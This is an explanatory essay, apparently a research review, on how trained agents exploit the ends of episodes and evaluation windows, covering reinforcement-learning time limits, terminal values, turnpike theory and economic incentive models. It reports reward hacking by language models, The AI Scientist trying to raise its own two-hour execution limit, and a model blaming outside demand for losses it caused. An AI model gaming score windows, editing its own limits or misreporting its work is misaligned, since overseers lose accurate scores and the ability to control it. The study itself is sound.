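# How Trained Agents Exploit the Ends of Episodes and Evaluation Windows

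## What an episode and an evaluation window are, and how agents exploit their ends

An agent scored over a fixed period can sometimes raise its score by acting differently just before the period ends, or by delaying losses and harms until afterward. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the year's sales may offer discounts in late December to customers who had planned to order in January. The bonus goes up, but the firm earns less on those orders and starts the new year without them. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days and graded them on the company's cash at the end. The best run of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ended with $11.3 million, although the company had no customers left by day 420.

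The manager is exploiting a closing date. The software company's run is harder to classify. It may be another example of this, sensible play in a game that stops on day 500, or just bad management.

### Rewards, episodes and two kinds of ending

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of interaction, after which the environment resets. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives the example of a bird that learns over many days which fields hold food. Each day would be an episode.

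The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step *t* of an episode that stops at step *T* as

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The horizon is how far ahead the sum counts rewards. The sum leaves out anything that happens after step *T*, and this changes which policy is best as *T* approaches.

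During training, the agent tries actions, at first more or less at random. When a run brings a higher return than usual, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make that run's actions more likely, and after a poor run it makes them less likely. Over many runs, this strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not the designers intended it. An action that gains one point during the episode and does ten points' worth of damage after the reset counts as a gain of one.

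Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way the designers did not intend. DeepMind (2020) compares it to a student who may copy a classmate's answers when the homework mark is the only reward. Exploiting a boundary is one kind of reward hacking. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes language models more prone to reward hacking in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports substantially higher rates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero than for its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, and links the difference to reinforcement learning after pre-training. The benchmark covers many kinds of evaluation weakness, so the result supports a general link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking but is little evidence about boundaries in particular.

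An episode can end by termination or by truncation. Termination is part of the task, such as a robot falling, while truncation is imposed from outside it, usually by a time limit. *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for the Gymnasium library of training environments, explains how learning code should treat each. After a termination there is no more reward to earn, so the algorithm uses the last reward alone as the value of the final step. After a truncation the run would have continued, so the algorithm should bootstrap, which means adding an estimate of the future reward from the state where the run stopped. Older versions of the software reported both endings through a single "done" signal, so a lot of code treated every time limit as the end of the task. Pardo and colleagues point out that this trains the agent for a short, finite task when the designers wanted a policy that could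 continue indefinitely. In a match of fixed length, however, the time limit is a termination because it is part of the game, and the agent needs to know how much time remains.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which the label on an episode's end strongly affected what a policy learned. A human expert could press an emergency stop while the policy was running. When the training code marked those stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward for interventions was always zero. Ending the episode early acted as a penalty because it removed all the reward the policy could still have earned. Marking the stops as truncations fixed the problem, because the value of the next state then still counted.

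### Where the window closes for a language-model agent

People who test language models do not always use the term "episode", but every scored task has an evaluation window, the period in which events count towards the score. The window closes when the tests run on the code, when the timer stops, when the simulated year ends, or when a human rater clicks on the better answer. The agent's actions may still have effects long after that.

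Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) examined this gap in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* In a typical test, the model works until it reports that it has finished or the run reaches a success condition, a timeout or an action limit. The evaluator then scores whatever state it finds. They replayed a fixed sequence of tool calls, with no model involved, against a small service that applied a requested change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring at the moment the run stopped gave 50 successes in 200 runs, all in runs without a delay. Scoring after the change had settled gave 200 successes from the same actions. They chose the delays themselves, so the results don't measure how often real benchmarks mislabel a run. Their review of ten public agent benchmarks is more worrying. Six did not state what happens to work still unfinished when the run stops, two stated it in part, and the question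 did not arise for the other two.

The agent often influences when the window ends, too. An interactive test may end, and grading begin, when the agent calls a particular tool, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) notes. When a human rates the agent, the window ends very early. According to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), one-session preference tests reveal little about effects such as regret, entrenched beliefs or gradual over-reliance, because these build up over weeks of use.

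The designers' idea of an episode may also differ from the period that training acts on. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* calls the designers' unit the "intuitive episode", such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, that period cannot exceed six months, because consequences after training ends cannot have influenced an update, but it may be much shorter. Determining its length requires examining the training process closely, and preferably running an experiment.

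Carlsmith adds that a short incentivized episode does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could end up wanting gold coins for all time, if that goal scores as well during the ten minutes as wanting coins only for that period. Training would have neither encouraged nor discouraged caring about what happens afterward.

### Five behaviours at the boundary

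Exploits of a boundary take several forms, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

- An end sprint is a change of behaviour in the last steps that raises the score and would be a mistake if the run continued. Example: a simulated hopping robot throws itself forward as its time runs out.
- A deferred cost is a cost caused inside the window that has to be paid after it closes. Example: a buyer lets the shelves run down in the last week of the quarter and leaves the next quarter to refill them.
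- A late harm is damage to other people or systems that appears only after scoring. Example: a chatbot earns a good rating tonight for an answer that deepens a dependence its user will notice next month.
- Moving results across the boundary means changing the date on which a gain or loss counts. Example: the sales manager signs January's orders in December.
- Changing when the episode ends means acting on the clock, or on whatever else stops the run. Example: an automated research system, out of time, edits its own time limit.

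The last example is real. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that writes and runs its own experiments, had a two-hour limit on each execution. After hitting that limit, it tried to raise it to four hours instead of making the experiment run faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the code change.

An agent can also gain by ending an episode early. Suppose a controller for an electric motor receives only negative rewards. If exceeding the motor's safe limits ends the episode and the penalty is small, the controller loses the least reward by exceeding them. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) describes this danger and suggests a penalty of −1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This equals the total discounted reward of an agent that receives −1 at every step forever. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is −100. As long as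 no step's reward is below −1, ending the episode early can never give a higher return than continuing.

### Moving the boundary to see whether the behaviour follows

Odd behaviour near the end of a run is weak evidence that an agent is exploiting the end, because the end differs from the beginning in many ways. A better test is to move or hide the boundary, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour moves with it. For example, a robot might dive at step 290 of 300. If the same training with a limit of 1,000 steps produces a dive at about step 990, the limit caused the dive. If the robot still dives at step 290, the cause is probably something it meets there, such as a slope.

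Designers can hide the boundary from an agent by ending the episode with some probability at each step, so that the agent cannot know which step is last. They can also leave the remaining time out of the agent's inputs. Pardo and colleagues trained the same algorithm with and without this input, and only the agents that received it could adjust their risk-taking to the time left.

This test can mislead because an agent that has always trained with the same limit can keep time by counting from the start, as Pardo and colleagues observe. If the experimenter lengthens its run without retraining it, the agent may well still dive at step 300. The dive is then a habit produced by the old boundary, though it looks like indifference to the boundary. The experimenter therefore has to move the boundary during training or tell the agent about the change.

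A second trap is that an agent may cause delayed harm at a steady rate from the first step to the last, so nothing unusual happens near the end. Detecting this requires lengthening the period that counts during training and checking whether the harm shrinks.

The condition "everything else fixed" is also hard to meet. Chen and colleagues ran their company simulation for 50 days as well as 500, and no model finished above its starting cash. But running a new company for 50 days is a different problem from running an old one for its last 50 days, so the shorter run does little to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's customers disappeared.

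Casheekar and Tangirala's replay does the reverse of this test, holding the actions fixed and changing when they are scored. It measures how much a score depends on when it is taken, and so how much an agent might gain from the boundary. It does not measure whether any agent pursues that gain.

### Correct play and poor foresight

If a task really does end, an agent is right to plan for the end. A runner who collapses just past the finishing line has not cheated. The hopping robot's dive is also right if the aim is to cover the greatest distance in a fixed time. If the aim is a robot that can keep moving, the dive is a failure because it ends in a fall, and Pardo and colleagues describe the policy as not viable for that purpose. The dive is an exploit when the period being scored differs from the period the designers care about, and the behaviour alone can't show whether they differ.

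GPT-5.6 Sol's company was graded on its cash at day 500, when the simulation ended. Letting customers leave was therefore within the rules, although the owner of a real company would object. It also seems not to have been an especially good strategy. The best run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week and finished with more cash, 12.6 million dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. With so few runs, and none with a different end date, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol was exploiting the end of the episode.

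Poor foresight can be mistaken for exploitation because both leave damage behind, but poor foresight usually lowers the agent's score, while exploitation raises it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. In some quarters, restaurants and caterers that received short deliveries cut their orders over the following weeks. In 21.4% of 323 such quarters, run with nine models, the model wrote down the link between its shortfalls and the falling orders. In 3.7%, it also extended protection to all six customer accounts within three mornings of writing it down. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, and it didn't switch on protection until day 71.

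The 3.7% figure excludes models that protected their customers from the start, as some did. In the customer-loss quarters, for example, Gemini 4 Argon had full protection in place by day 14. The models that failed to act still gained nothing by it, because much of the lost business fell within the quarter. The grader also wrote down stock that could not sell in time and charged for customer demand lost over the 28 days after the close, which Bansal and colleagues included to block quarter-end gaming.

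The score does not always distinguish a short-sighted agent from one that exploits the boundary, because a short-sighted agent's damage may happen to fall outside the window, which raises its score. Comparing early and late parts of the run can help. An agent is probably short-sighted if it causes delayed damage as readily in the first week, when the damage will lower its score, as in the last week, when it won't. An agent that causes such damage only when the effects will fall outside the window is exploiting the boundary.

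Training can select a behaviour that exploits a boundary even if the agent has no representation of that boundary. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to perform it given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does perform it.

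One experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting gives a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that only the present reward counted. The intended behaviour was to defect every time, and simple learners did so. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation could now reach high levels, even though the rewards were the same. A learner that happened to cooperate got higher rewards in later rounds, so it scored well at the end of the interval and was copied.

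None of those learners needed to track time or plan ahead. The selection step compared policies over more than a single round, so it favoured those that did well over that longer period. By the same logic, selection over a window that is too short will favour policies that happen to delay their harmful effects until after it ends. When Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own earlier cooperation, the effect disappeared in these simple tests but persisted in their simulated news recommender.

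## Why the best policy changes as the end approaches

The return leaves out everything after the last step, so the share of an action's later effects that it counts falls from nearly all at the start of the episode to almost none at the end. An action that would be a bad choice at the start can therefore be the best one available at the end, even though nothing in the environment has changed except the time.

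### Working backward from the last step

The standard way to find the best policy for a task of fixed length is to start from its end. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state *s* with *k* steps left. When no steps are left there is nothing more to earn, so $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state. Each of the other values follows from the one before it:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma V_{k-1}(S')\right]$$

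Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a*, and *S′* is the state it leads to. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two left, the agent must also weigh the reward it could get on the last step, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. The best action in a given state can change with *k* because $V_{k-1}$ does. Pardo and colleagues picture the task as a stack of copies of the environment, one for each time step, in which every action moves the agent into the next copy.

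Their "Last Moment" problem has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap with no exit, and each further step there costs 1. Suppose there is no discounting and *k* steps are left, counting the jump itself. The jump earns 1 and the remaining *k* − 1 steps cost 1 each, so its value is

$$1 - (k - 1) = 2 - k$$

With ten steps left, jumping loses 8 points. With two left it breaks even, and on the last step it gains 1. The best policy is therefore to stay for *T* − 1 steps and then jump.

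An agent that can't tell the time cannot follow this policy, because A looks the same at every step. In episodes of three steps or more, its best policy is never to jump. It may also learn inaccurate values. Many algorithms bootstrap at every step except the last, where they use the reward alone. If the agent can't tell which step is last, both rules adjust the same estimate. As Pardo and colleagues explain, the estimate then settles at an inaccurate average. Withholding the time from the agent therefore prevents the last-minute jump but can make learning less stable.

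### Putting a value on the final state

The jump is worthwhile because $V_0$ is zero for both the trap and A. Designers can change this by adding a terminal value, an amount that depends on the final state.

Suppose they want an agent that would do well if the run continued forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent in the trap would lose 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The terminal value of B is therefore −10. That of A is 0, because the agent can stay there for free. A jump on the last step is now worth

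$$1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$$

while staying is worth 0. The jump is also worth −8 with two steps left, or twenty, so the time remaining no longer matters. This holds for other tasks too. If $V_0$ already equals the value of continuing forever under the best policy, the recursion returns the same values at every step, and one policy is best throughout.

The trap's terminal value doesn't have to be accurate to make the last jump a loss. It only has to be below about −1.11. At −1, jumping would still gain 0.1. If the immediate gain were larger, the terminal value would have to be lower.

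A suitable figure is easy to find for a puzzle with two states, but for a company or a large piece of software it requires a forecast. In reinforcement learning, the figure usually comes from bootstrapping at the time limit, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. They caution that this method needs reliable predictions, which require enough exploration. An agent that has rarely visited the trap may greatly underestimate how bad it is to be there.

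### Endings that arrive at random

Designers can instead assign no value to the final state and make the ending unpredictable. Suppose the run continues after each step with probability 0.9, and rewards are not discounted. An agent that jumps earns 1 and then spends an average of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 more steps in the trap. The jump is worth 1 − 9 = −8, the same as before.

The two figures agree because a reward *t* steps ahead counts only if the run lasts that long, which happens with probability 0.9 to the power *t*, the same weight a discount factor of 0.9 would give it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states the general result that if a run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, regardless of what the agent does, its expected total reward equals the discounted reward of a run that never stops.

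*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this equivalence to choose discount factors for engineering. In its example, a controller adjusts a process once an hour, and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching discount factor is about 0.999998. A factor of 0.99 would suit a process expected to last about four days.

If the chance of continuing is *q*, the jump in the Last Moment problem is worth

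$$1 - \frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is negative only when *q* is greater than one half. At *q* = 0.4 the jump gains a third of a point on average, and the agent should jump at once. The threshold rises with the jump's payoff. If the jump were worth 20 points, *q* would have to exceed 20/21, or about 0.95, to deter it.

Adding discounting to a random ending weakens the deterrent, because the weight on the next step becomes γ times *q*. If both are 0.7, the weight is 0.49 and the agent gains by jumping, although either factor alone would have deterred it.

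Slow harms are harder to deter. Suppose an action loses the agent 10 points 50 steps later. When *q* is 0.9, the run has about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long, so the expected loss is only 0.05 points. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures how far ahead rewards matter with an "effective horizon", the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small fraction of the total discount weight. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 44 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 steps for 0.99. A random ending removes the sharp boundary, but an agent still has little reason to avoid damage far beyond the effective horizon.

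The distribution of episode lengths matters too. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that any random episode length is equivalent to discounting each step's reward by the probability that the episode reaches that step. Suppose the length is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. At step 8, an agent expects one more step, so jumping breaks even. At step 9, jumping gains half a point on average, and at step 10 it gains a full point. An agent that can count its steps will therefore still jump near the maximum length. A constant chance of stopping at each step avoids this problem because the expected number of remaining steps never changes.

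### Why optimal paths leave the turnpike

Economists studied this end effect in models of long-term planning well before it came up in reinforcement learning. Frank Ramsey described it in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938, and in 1958 Paul Samuelson and co-authors named it after the turnpike, an American toll road. A driver on a long journey does best to join the turnpike, even if it lies off the direct route, and to leave it near the destination. Similarly, the best long plan for an economy moves quickly to the most productive steady course, stays on it for most of the period, and leaves it near the end.

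Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a version of this for controllable systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Let $\bar{x}$ be the best steady state, $x_0$ the starting state, $x_1$ the required final state and *T* the length of the plan. When *T* is large enough, the optimal path satisfies

$$\|x(t) - \bar{x}\| \le C\left(\|x_0 - \bar{x}\| + \|x_1 - \bar{x}\|\right)\left(e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)}\right)$$

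The term $e^{-\nu t}$ is large only near the start, and $e^{-\nu(T-t)}$ is large only near the end, so the path stays close to the steady state in between. Because *C* and ν do not depend on *T*, a longer plan has a longer middle, but its closing stretch lasts about as long. Lengthening an episode therefore makes an end sprint a smaller part of the run but does not eliminate it.

A path may leave the steady course because the plan requires a particular final state or, as *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) notes, simply because leaving lowers the total cost. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate the second case with a fishery. The stock of fish regrows, but more slowly or not at all when the fleet fishes harder. The best steady stock is 2.75, with a fishing rate of 2.25 out of a possible 5. The optimal plan brings the stock to that level,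 holds it there, and then fishes at the maximum rate until time runs out. If we count negative cost as income, the fleet earns about 5.1 per unit of time on the steady course and almost 15 when it first switches to full fishing. Income then falls as the stock shrinks, but the plan ends before the losses outweigh the gain.

Faulwasser and Grüne attribute the heavy fishing at the end of the plan to a fall in the value of the remaining fish. An extra unit of stock is worth about 1.27 on the steady course, because it improves later catches, but nothing at the end of the plan.

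The paper also shows how a badly chosen correction can distort the path. In one variant, with different running costs and a large bonus for the final stock, the optimal path left its steady course to increase that bonus. In another, the plan had to leave the steady course because the required final stock was 3, while the best steady stock was 3.64. To keep the path steady until the end, the terminal value has to match what the stock was worth in the middle of the plan.

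Engineers face the same problem in model predictive control, a method used to run industrial processes. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Each plan may end in wasteful steps that the controller never carries out, but those steps can still affect the first one, especially if the plan is short.

*Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* (Faulwasser and Zanon, 2020) compared three ways of ending the plan for a simulated chemical reactor. In the reactor's best steady state, two concentrations are 0.5.

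| End of the plan | Plan length needed for stability | Lasting deviation from the best steady state |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal value or requirement | 1 step or more, depending on the accuracy wanted | Below 0.076 × e^(−0.29*N*) for a plan of *N* steps |
| Must finish at the steady state | 7 steps | None |
| Terminal value based on steady-state prices | 1 step | None |

Without any correction, the bound on the deviation is about 0.057 for a one-step plan and 0.004 for a ten-step plan. Requiring the plan to finish at the steady state removes the deviation, but the plan then needs seven steps because the controller cannot reach that state sooner from some starting points. With a terminal value that credits each unit of one substance with 100 and each unit of the other with 200, a one-step plan is enough. In this one example, a good terminal value replaces most of the planning.

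*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) studies a different correction. Its controller adds the weighted cost of a second, shorter plan that starts where the main plan ends. Increasing the weight lets the main plan end in a suitable region in a wider range of situations, without a rule that forces it to.

### Limits on search and limits on reward

The reactor controller gains nothing from the distortion in its plans, because it keeps running after each plan would have ended and its mistakes hurt its later performance. Chess programs of the early 1970s had a similar problem, which *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) called the horizon effect. These programs searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula based largely on the pieces left on the board. Anything that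 neither the search nor the formula detected had no influence on the program's choice of move.

Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example in which a program playing White searches three half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead. Black is about to trap White's bishop by advancing a pawn. If White moves the bishop first, the search includes Black's advance, and the program detects the loss. If White first pushes a pawn that Black has to capture, the search ends before the trap closes, so the program scores the bishop as safe and pushes the pawn. This loses the pawn, and the bishop is still threatened on the next turn. The program may then give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

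Searching a little further only partly solves the problem. Some programs extended their preferred line of play by two half-moves, which exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes longer. Programs also continued the search through any pending captures before scoring a position. In Berliner's example, this final search failed because it considered only captures, and the move that trapped the bishop was not a capture. Berliner's solution was to apply the same rules in the final search as in the main search.

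The scoring formula acts as a terminal value, and here it is wrong because it counts a bishop that is bound to be captured as safe. Other agents' terminal values can fail in the same way, by missing damage that is already set to occur after the window closes.

The horizon effect is a form of poor foresight. The chess game continues after the search stops, so the program's mistake still affects the outcome, and a better search would improve its results. In the Last Moment problem, penalties after the last step never count, so a perfect planner would jump at the end, while a worse one might not find the jump. More computing power can therefore reduce damage from a limited search, but it may increase damage from scoring that stops too early. Another way to tell poor foresight from exploitation may be to let the agent plan further ahead under the same scoring and see whether the damage shrinks.

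### Games with a known last round

When several agents play together, a known ending can change their behaviour from the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game. In each round, one player can give up an amount *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Players swap roles and change partners after each round. All players gain if they all donate.

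Suppose all the players know that the game lasts 100 rounds. In round 100, a donor has no future benefits to protect, so it does better to keep its money. The players can foresee this, so nothing a donor does in round 99 will affect round 100, and the donor in round 99 keeps its money too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that refusing in every round is the only equilibrium in which each player's strategy remains best from every point in the game onward, even if everyone can see the full history. All the players end up with less than if they had cooperated, whereas the agent in the Last Moment problem scores higher by jumping.

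Cooperation can survive when there is no fixed last round. Suppose players help only those who have never refused to help. A donor gives up *c* now and can expect *b* in the next round, when the roles switch. Donating is worthwhile if γ*b* is at least *c*, which means the discount factor γ must be at least *c*/*b*. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, a discount factor of one third is enough. A one-third chance of another round would have the same effect, because random endings are equivalent to discounting.

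Even when the ending is uncertain, refusing is still the only equilibrium if only the two players in a round can see what the donor did, because nobody else can respond to it later. Backward induction also assumes that the players reason correctly and expect the others to do so. Zhu and colleagues found that chat models often donated where the theory predicts refusal.

### Bonuses and penalties for every step

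So far the agent has had no influence over when the episode ends. If it has some, the sign of the ordinary rewards matters. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple test. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. One version gives a reward of +1 at every step, and the other gives −1.

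With a limit of ten steps, an agent in the positive version earns 10 points by staying to the end and 1 by leaving on the first step. In the negative version, it loses 10 points by staying and 1 by leaving on the first step. The best policy is therefore to stay in the positive version and leave immediately in the negative one, although the two tasks are otherwise the same.

Adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c* times the episode's length to the undiscounted return. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the ranking if the agent can change the length. Adding 2 to every reward turns the negative version of the test into the positive one.

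The cause is again that the value after the end is zero, which is better than a series of penalties and worse than a series of bonuses. Designers can accidentally bias an agent toward longer or shorter episodes in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's actions from an expert's and the agent earns more reward when its actions resemble the expert's. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), some of this method's reward formulas are always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong its episodes, and others are always negative, which encourages it to end them quickly.

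The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. An agent that prolongs every episode will do well on a task that only requires staying upright, even if it has learned little from the expert. *DERAIL* uses both signs because an algorithm with a fixed bias does well on one version and badly on the other.

Designers often penalize an agent for each step so that it reaches a goal quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that if an episode can end in several ways, a large penalty may lead the agent to end it without finishing the task. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and receives 20 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, for a total of −30. If it can also end the episode by driving off a ledge five steps away, its total is −5, so it scores higher by driving off the ledge.

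One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. This removes the general preference for ending or prolonging episodes, but a single value for all endings does not distinguish reaching the goal from driving off the ledge. The penalty in the electric motor example, which works like the trap's value of −10, avoids this problem because it applies only to failure.

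### What an agent needs to exploit an ending

An agent can gain from a boundary only if some effects of its actions outlast the evaluation window. If all the penalties for jumping came before the end of the episode, jumping would never be worthwhile. The score must also fail to account for those later effects, either because the designers included no terminal value or because the one they included, like the chess formula, omits them.

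To time its behaviour to the end, the agent also needs some cue to when the end will come, or some control over it. The cue can be indirect, such as the distance a simulated robot has travelled, an example from Pardo and colleagues, which rises with time. A memory of earlier observations can also help. The agent may therefore still be able to tell that the end is near after the clock is removed from its inputs.

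If the harm takes longer to appear than the whole window lasts, the agent can exploit the window without any cue about when it ends. Suppose the trap's penalties began 100 steps after the jump and episodes lasted only 50 steps. Jumping at any step would then increase the agent's total reward, whether or not it could see the clock. The designers would have to lengthen the window or add a terminal value for the trap.

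## Economic models of agents rewarded before the consequences are known

Employers often face the same problem as designers who score an agent too early. A loan officer's bonus, for example, is usually paid before anyone knows which loans will default. Economists have worked out how people can exploit this timing, and when delaying pay or improving inspection would stop them.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

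Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, asks whether managers will sacrifice a company's future to raise this year's profits when investors know about the temptation. In Stein's model, managers are more prone to do this when they care more about the current share price. Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about the share price. Many economists thought managers would not make this sacrifice, reasoning that nobody can systematically fool investors.

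A company's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts at random, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the reported total. The manager can secretly add an amount *b* to this year's earnings by giving up *c*(*b*) next year, for instance by neglecting customers. The first dollar costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the return that shareholders require, and each further dollar costs more. Borrowing from next year's earnings therefore always makes the company less valuable. The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at this year's price and keeps the rest.

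Investors correct the reported earnings for the borrowing they expect, and then use the corrected figure to forecast later years. An unexpected extra dollar raises their forecast for every later year by α₀, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when earnings contain less noise. The company's market value then rises by α₀/*r*. The manager can't change what investors expect, so they borrow until the gain from one more dollar equals its cost:

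$$1 + \frac{\pi \alpha_0}{r} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c'(b)}{1+r}$$

The left side is the extra dollar plus the higher price of the shares the manager sells. The right side is the loss next year on the shares the manager keeps. If π is zero, the manager doesn't borrow. If *r* is 10%, π is 0.1 and α₀ is 0.2, the manager will give up as much as $1.47 of next year's earnings for a dollar now, although anything above $1.10 is a loss to the company.

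Suppose the manager reaches that point at $1 million, and the cost of each extra dollar rises evenly from $1.10 to $1.47. The borrowing then costs about $1.28 million the next year. If the manager borrows every year, each report gains $1 million from new borrowing and loses $1.28 million to the previous year's, so the company reports $0.28 million less than an honest one would. Investors understand this and add the difference back. But if the manager stopped, this year's report would fall by $1 million. Investors would take this as bad news about the business and cut its value by $2 million, so the manager keeps borrowing.

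This behaviour defers costs but doesn't intensify towards a final date, because every year's report ends an evaluation window. Correcting the results for the expected exaggeration doesn't remove the incentive. Making the borrowing from future earnings visible would help, as would making the manager less dependent on the current share price. Stein expects managers to spare investments that investors can easily see, such as factories, which makes the behaviour hard to detect in company accounts. He also expects less of it in start-ups, because their current earnings reveal little about their future.

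Stein gives one suggestive company case. In 1980 the semiconductor manufacturer Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's own earnings until 1985, when a change in accounting rules made Analog include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research spending kept growing.

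### Imitating skill with a rare loss

Borrowing is certain to bring a cost next year, but a fund manager can instead risk a loss that will probably not occur while investors are watching. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, show that managers with no skill can use such risks to collect much of the money meant for skilled ones. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), sets out the argument in detail.

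A bet that returns 10% with probability 10/11 and loses everything with probability 1/11 has an expected gain of zero, because each dollar staked is worth 10/11 × $1.10 = $1 on average. Suppose a manager stakes an entire fund, initially $100 million, on this bet every year and takes 20% of each year's gain as a fee. The chance of five years without a loss is (10/11)⁵, or about 62%, and the manager then collects $2 million in the first year and $11.7 million in total. Allowing for the chance of a loss, the manager's expected fees over the five years are about $8.8 million, which is exactly what the investors can expect to lose.

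The manager can construct this bet by selling options that each pay $1 if some unlikely event occurs by the end of the year, such as a very large rise in the stock market. If the event has a probability of 1/11, the fund can sell 110 million options for $10 million and hold $110 million to cover them. It keeps all of this if the event doesn't happen and pays it all out if it does. More generally, a manager can multiply the fund by a chosen factor *x* with probability 1/*x*, and so can imitate any series of good returns with a probability of 1 divided by the product of the factors. Foster and Young calculate how often a faked record would survive:

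| Faked return above the benchmark, per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Evaluating managers for longer exposes most of those who fake very high returns, but few of those who fake modest ones. More frequent reports don't help, because a manager can replace one yearly bet with 365 much safer daily ones and still have a 62% chance of going five years without losing a bet.

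Paying the manager only at the end doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the benchmark doubles over ten years and the manager receives 20% of the fund's final excess return. A manager who fakes an excess return of 3% a year on a $100 million fund has a 74% chance of earning $13.8 million. Making managers invest in their own funds is also a weak deterrent, partly because they can offset the risk with private trades.

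A clawback lets investors recover earlier pay after a later loss, and they can require a deposit to make sure there is money to recover. Suppose a manager deposits $10 million and receives a fee only after five straight years of 10% returns. An unskilled manager has a 38% chance of losing the deposit, for an expected loss of $3.8 million, and a 62% chance of earning the fee. Accepting these terms is worthwhile if the fee is above about $6.1 million. A skilled manager never loses the deposit, but gives up the $6.1 million that it could have earned if invested at 10% for five years, and so needs the same fee. Any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk therefore keeps out skilled ones too.

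Showing investors how the manager invests, not just the returns, would reduce the problem. Foster and Young caution that it is very hard to design risk measures that a manager cannot evade with options and similar contracts.

### How long to hold back pay

Deferring pay is more useful when time reveals what someone did. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out how long an employer should wait before paying. In the basic model, which a 2019 version sets out in full, an employee acts once, either carefully or carelessly. The employer can't see which, but receives evidence over time. It can withhold a bonus but can't make the employee pay anything. Neither side minds risk, but the employee is more impatient than the employer.

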